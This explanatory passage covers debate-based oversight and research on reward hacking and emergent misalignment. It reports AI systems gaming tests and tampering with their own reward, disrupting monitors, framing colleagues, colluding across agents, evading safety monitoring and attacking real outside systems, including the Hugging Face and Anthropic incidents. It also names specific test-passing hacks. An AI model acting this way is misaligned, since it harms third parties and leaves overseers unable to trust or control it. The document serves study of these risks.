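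In prover-estimator debate, the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the 100-step case, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99 percent. A prover that doesn't know which step is false can't find anything wrong with these numbers, but the conclusion is still in doubt, because all 100 steps would be true only 37 percent of the time if they were independent.

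Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can win against any estimator if it can divide its claim into solvable subclaims in a "stable" way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the division is stable, using about as much computation as the prover.

An argument is stable if slightly changing the probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly change how likely its conclusion is. An argument that needs all 100 steps to be true is unstable, since lowering each step's probability from 100 to 99 percent can lower the conclusion's probability to 37 percent. An argument that needs only 90 of 100 independent tests to pass is much more stable, because at least 90 would still pass almost every time after the same reduction.

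The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments. These might include a mathematical proof in which every line matters, unless the prover can find a more stable argument for the same result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is better to reject unstable arguments than to accept them, because the protocol can't tell the correct ones from the false ones. They add that people should in any case be suspicious of conclusions that depend on combining many imprecise judgements very exactly.

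The proofs also assume that the debaters respond nearly optimally to their rewards. The honest estimator gets its probabilities by practising repeatedly against a prover whose strategy stays fixed, but in real training both models would keep changing. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this.

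Experiments on debate lag behind the theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most have used language models as both debaters and judges, and there are some signs that debate makes the judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. These experiments are weaker evidence about whether debate would help human judges, particularly when one debater has trained at length to win.

### Can a model exploit the assistant?

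A critic or debater that influences the reward is part of the reward interpreter. A policy in training could therefore learn to exploit it, much as policies have exploited language models used as judges. If the critic or debater is similar to the model it checks, the two may also miss the same errors.

Unlike a fixed reward function, the assistant can keep learning. In a debate, each model gains exactly what the other loses, so if one finds a trick, training rewards the other for exposing it. This should also discourage the two from cooperating against the judge. But training may still end with one model much better than the other, and then the judge hears only one competent case.

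Another answer is that the overseer doesn't have to trust the assistant. The estimator's guarantee is meant to hold even when provers lie, and the judge decides only a small question at the end. But the theory assumes the judge answers that question correctly, and the raters got a question as small as whether a robot's hand was touching an object wrong. Debate would have helped them only if one of the models could have offered better evidence, such as a view from a second camera.

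Developers can also check an assistant by planting errors and counting how many it finds. The count is informative only if the planted errors resemble the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version of the method had ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3 percent of the time, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On Wen and colleagues' own models, the detector did little better than guessing. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because those models came from the disputed training set-up. Even so, a developer whose assistant catches every planted error should also test it on errors that nobody planted, which requires an independent and probably expensive way of finding them.

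## Does learning to exploit rewards make a model harmful elsewhere?

Some hacks will probably get past any grader, critic or overseer during a long training run. How much this matters depends partly on what the hack does. Faking a pass in a sealed test container harms nobody, but the energy-grid agent's hack in Marklund and colleagues' example is itself harmful, because it loosens the thresholds that protect the grid.

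Whether the harm spreads also depends on what the model learns. Suppose training repeatedly rewards a model for faking a passing result. The model might learn only that trick and behave normally wherever the trick doesn't apply. It might learn to do whatever its grader rewards, which would make it dangerous in any situation it treated as graded. Or it might come to act like the sort of assistant that cheats, and misbehave even where it had nothing to gain.

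All of these earn the same reward during training, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing the model in situations it hasn't trained on. To show that hacking caused any misbehaviour they find, they also need a comparison model trained the same way but without the loophole.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on whether minor hacks lead to worse ones. The researchers trained a language model in a series of environments where it could earn reward through increasingly serious cheating. At first it only had to echo a user's political views. Later it could mark unfinished tasks on a checklist as complete. The researchers then tested the model, without training it there, in an environment where it could edit a version of its own code to get a much higher reward.

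A model trained on the curriculum tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. If its true rate were as high as 0.003 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases in that many trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison is evidence that the curriculum contributed to the behavior, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private scratchpad to plan in. The experiment also shows only that learning one kind of hack can lead to another. Editing the reward function increases the reward, so a model that had learned to do whatever scores well would do it even if it had not become malicious in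 any broader way.

Training the model to stop flattering users cut the rate of tampering substantially, but not to zero. Adding ordinary harmlessness training did not change the rate significantly. A developer who noticed only the flattery and trained it away would therefore have left some of the tampering in place.

### Hacking in real coding environments

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in the coding environments Anthropic uses for its own products later misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They describe the set-up and repeat much of it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

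The Anthropic team first made sure that its models knew of some hacks. It described the hacks in the instructions for each task, or trained the model beforehand on synthetic documents about them, much as Højmark and colleagues did with claims about graders. The standard documents neither stressed nor played down any link between reward hacking and misalignment.

The models then went through reinforcement learning on programming problems with three known loopholes. One hack made any answer count as equal to the correct one, another ended the program before the tests checked anything, and the third changed failures to passes in the test report.

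Finally, the researchers gave the models six tests of misalignment. Two were sets of questions, one about the model's goals and the other about matters such as self-preservation and autonomy. A third used open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. The other three gave the model a chance to disrupt a system that monitored it, to frame a colleague, or to respond to a coded offer of exfiltration, meaning the copying of the model out of its developer's control. The malign generalisation score is the average rate of misaligned answers.

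In Anthropic's experiment, this score rose only after reinforcement learning, not after training on the documents alone. This suggests that the rise came from practising the hacks rather than reading about them. The environments were real, but giving the model knowledge of the hacks was partly artificial, since it made them easier to find than they might otherwise have been. Golechha and colleagues consider this realistic enough, because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's pretraining data and may already have done so.

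### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to hack. This gave Qwen3-4B only modest protection against hacking, but they used it to stop the hack from affecting a model's behavior elsewhere, and found that it helped.

The usual explanation is that a model infers something about its own character from hacking. Golechha and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment happens when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Permission to hack prevents that shift, because doing what the instructions allow isn't bad.

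Suppose one assistant in a hundred is dishonest, and that when hacking is forbidden, a dishonest assistant hacks half the time and an honest one hacks one time in a hundred. If an assistant hacks despite the ban, the probability that it is dishonest rises from 1 percent to about 34 percent. If the user has allowed the hack and both kinds of assistant would do it half the time, the probability stays at 1 percent. A training update doesn't carry out this calculation, but a language model has learned from its pretraining text which kinds of behaviour go together, so strengthening one kind may strengthen the others unless something in the context, such as the user's permission, explains the behaviour.

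A drawback of inoculation is that the model still learns the hack. When Golechha and colleagues trained a model with six different instructions about hacking, it learned to hack under all of them, and soonest when they asked it to. Inoculation also protected less clearly against misalignment in their runs than in Anthropic's. On two of the tests, monitor disruption and framing a colleague, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. These results come from one small model with low rates of misalignment, so they are weak evidence against the method, but they suggest that its benefit depends on the model or on how it was trained.

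### What happened in open models

For the main replication, Golechha and colleagues used two sizes of Olmo 3, a family of models whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. They picked programming problems hard enough that honest solutions were rare. They also trained comparison models the same way but with the loopholes closed.

The researchers replaced Anthropic's judges, which had marked some confused or evasive answers from smaller models as misaligned. Their own judge flagged an answer only if it showed clearly bad intent, such as power-seeking or deliberate harm. Of the six tests, they dropped the one about goals, where many open models just reply that they have none, and the coded offer, which most of the models couldn't decipher.

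The table gives results for some of the models that learned to hack. The runs with hints in the prompt are among the most misaligned of their kind.

| Model and source of its knowledge | Frames a colleague | Disrupts its monitor | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
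| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, hints in the prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints in the prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |

The overall scores equal the sum of the four remaining tests' rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would make each score 50 percent higher. Either way, one or two tests produce most of the effect. For the model with the highest score in the table, the four rates add up to 77 percentage points, and 65 of those come from the test of framing a colleague. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of the open-ended questions.

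For Olmo 32B, the model that learned to hack from documents scored significantly higher for misalignment than its comparison model, which is good evidence that hacking contributed. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model also drifted towards misalignment. However, training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, significantly raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, which it did not do in Anthropic's experiment. In some runs where the researchers accidentally supplied both the documents and the hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack and became significantly less misaligned.

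So a model can learn to hack without becoming broadly harmful. Golechha and colleagues offer several guesses about why their effect was smaller and less consistent than Anthropic's. Their models had only three hacks to learn and may have simply memorised them, which would probably have little effect on other behaviour. Open models may also associate hacking less strongly with wrongdoing. Many have such a weak sense of identity that they struggle to name themselves, so they may not draw conclusions about their own character from the fact that they hack.

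The models' written reasoning gives some support to the memorisation guess. When training included a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, some models hacked even though their reasoning worked through the problem as if to solve it honestly. Models trained without the penalty reasoned explicitly about the hack and were more misaligned. But this comparison comes from very few runs, and a model that hides its reasoning about a hack may also hide its misalignment from a test.

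The tests might also underestimate misalignment if the model recognizes that it is being tested. When the researchers told a misaligned Olmo 32B model that it was in an evaluation, its misalignment fell by more than when they told it to act ethically. They are not confident in this result, which comes from small samples and only two models.

### When other models copy the hack

A hack can also cause problems in models that never trained on it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with the same three loopholes, and all four learned to hack. The researchers then took ten of one model's programs that had passed the faulty tests and gave them to other models as examples to consult while solving different problems.

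A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the faulty tests and failed a stricter check. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. Examples from models that had only read the documents, or that had trained on the loopholes without reading the documents, led to almost no hacking. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, some models kept passing the hack along after its original source had left.

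The copying model imitated working code in its context, without any training update or change in its character. The experiment shows that a company using several agents can get hacked code from one that never learned to hack. Having an agent review the code reduced this, although separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### A model trained on eighty flawed environments

Anthropic has seen hacks in its own models spread beyond their original setting. In February 2026, it undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model picked up the habit in other environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer.

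Anthropic's researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real environments to find out what would happen if nobody corrected such problems. Models had hacked these environments in earlier training, or reviewers had found them hackable. The exploits were much more varied than the three in the open-model replication, so memorising individual tricks would have worked less well.

The resulting model would take harmful actions to get a high score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it left its test environment and attacked internal systems and those of outside companies to get at an answer key. In one simulation, it described an outside company's systems as real and then attacked them. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward this. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

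But in tests with no apparent grader, or with no harmful option that would have earned a high score, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of attempts to sabotage safety research. They also found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, such as by accepting a low score now to protect its chances of higher scores later. This fits a model that has learned to do whatever gets a high score, rather than one that has come to see itself as bad. By contrast, the models that framed a colleague in the open replication seem to have learned something less closely tied to a grader.

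A model like this is hard to catch because it would behave well in tests that use ordinary conversations, where it can't earn a higher score by misbehaving. A developer would need tests in which a harmful act earns a high score, or a way to measure directly how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do.

The experiment is strong evidence that training on flawed environments can cause severe misbehaviour. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, and none of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. However, the final model had not only learned to hack but also had more reinforcement learning than the starting model. Comparing it with the public models partly addresses this problem, because they also had a lot of reinforcement learning, but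 they had safety training too. A model given the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a cleaner comparison.

Another language model also simulated the results of every action in these tests, so the actions had no real effects. Anthropic treats the tested model as a plausible guide to what its training might have produced if the company hadn't worked to find and fix faulty environments. As part of this work, in April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of those in use, for problems that included hacking and tasks that didn't work.

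### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harmful hack, whatever else the agents had learned. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

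Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a flag appear legitimate, including ways to alter the records of their own actions. Some searched Hugging Face for earlier runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR thinks they cared less about finding answers than about this, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated just by submitting the flags.

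In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. This doesn't fit a model that cares only about its own score, although other agents sometimes told the volunteers that they had already disqualified themselves and had nothing to lose.

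METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI looked into this by having its systems review records of past training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post with a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and again earned reward.

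OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the attack. In one run for the model that did most of the damage, probing of systems outside the task also became more common. The message board had a precedent in training in May, when agents that lacked a file they needed left notes for one another on a shared server. OpenAI thinks that training agents to cooperate through an official tool led them to cooperate through these improvised channels too, and that reward then reinforced this behavior.

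This is better evidence than a correlation, because OpenAI identified particular acts of cheating that training had rewarded and that resembled the later attack. But it isn't an experiment, and the models were also becoming more capable as they trained, which helps a model find more opportunities to cheat. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and it blames the attack on a combination of persistence, impossible tasks and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

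Anthropic's deliberately flawed model provides part of the missing comparison. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, it did many of the same things, while the model it started from did not. But the two companies' models and training differ, so this shows only that reward hacking could have caused the behaviour in the original attack.

The way OpenAI deployed the models also strongly affected whether they acted on whatever training had taught them. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the safeguards that its products have. When it later measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym, it found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

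### Anthropic's four incidents

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.

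Anthropic identifies two problems in the incidents. One is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions.

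The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have contributed. When researchers replayed the incident and reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it took three more steps after the reminder.

In August, Anthropic suggested that faulty training environments were at least partly responsible for this behavior, though it did not think they were the only cause. The later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common during training. It should have if the environments had been rewarding it directly. This is evidence against the simple explanation that reward hacking in training caused the biased reasoning. OpenAI, by contrast,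 found that cheating rose during training.

But the flat trend concerns biased reasoning, and recklessness is closer to what Anthropic's deliberately flawed model learned. Training could have made Mythos 5 more willing to do harm to complete a task without making its reasoning more biased. The other incidents suggest that a model can act recklessly without biased reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

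Newer models do better but still misbehave. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduces biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. It had also been repairing faulty environments over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing opportunities to hack.
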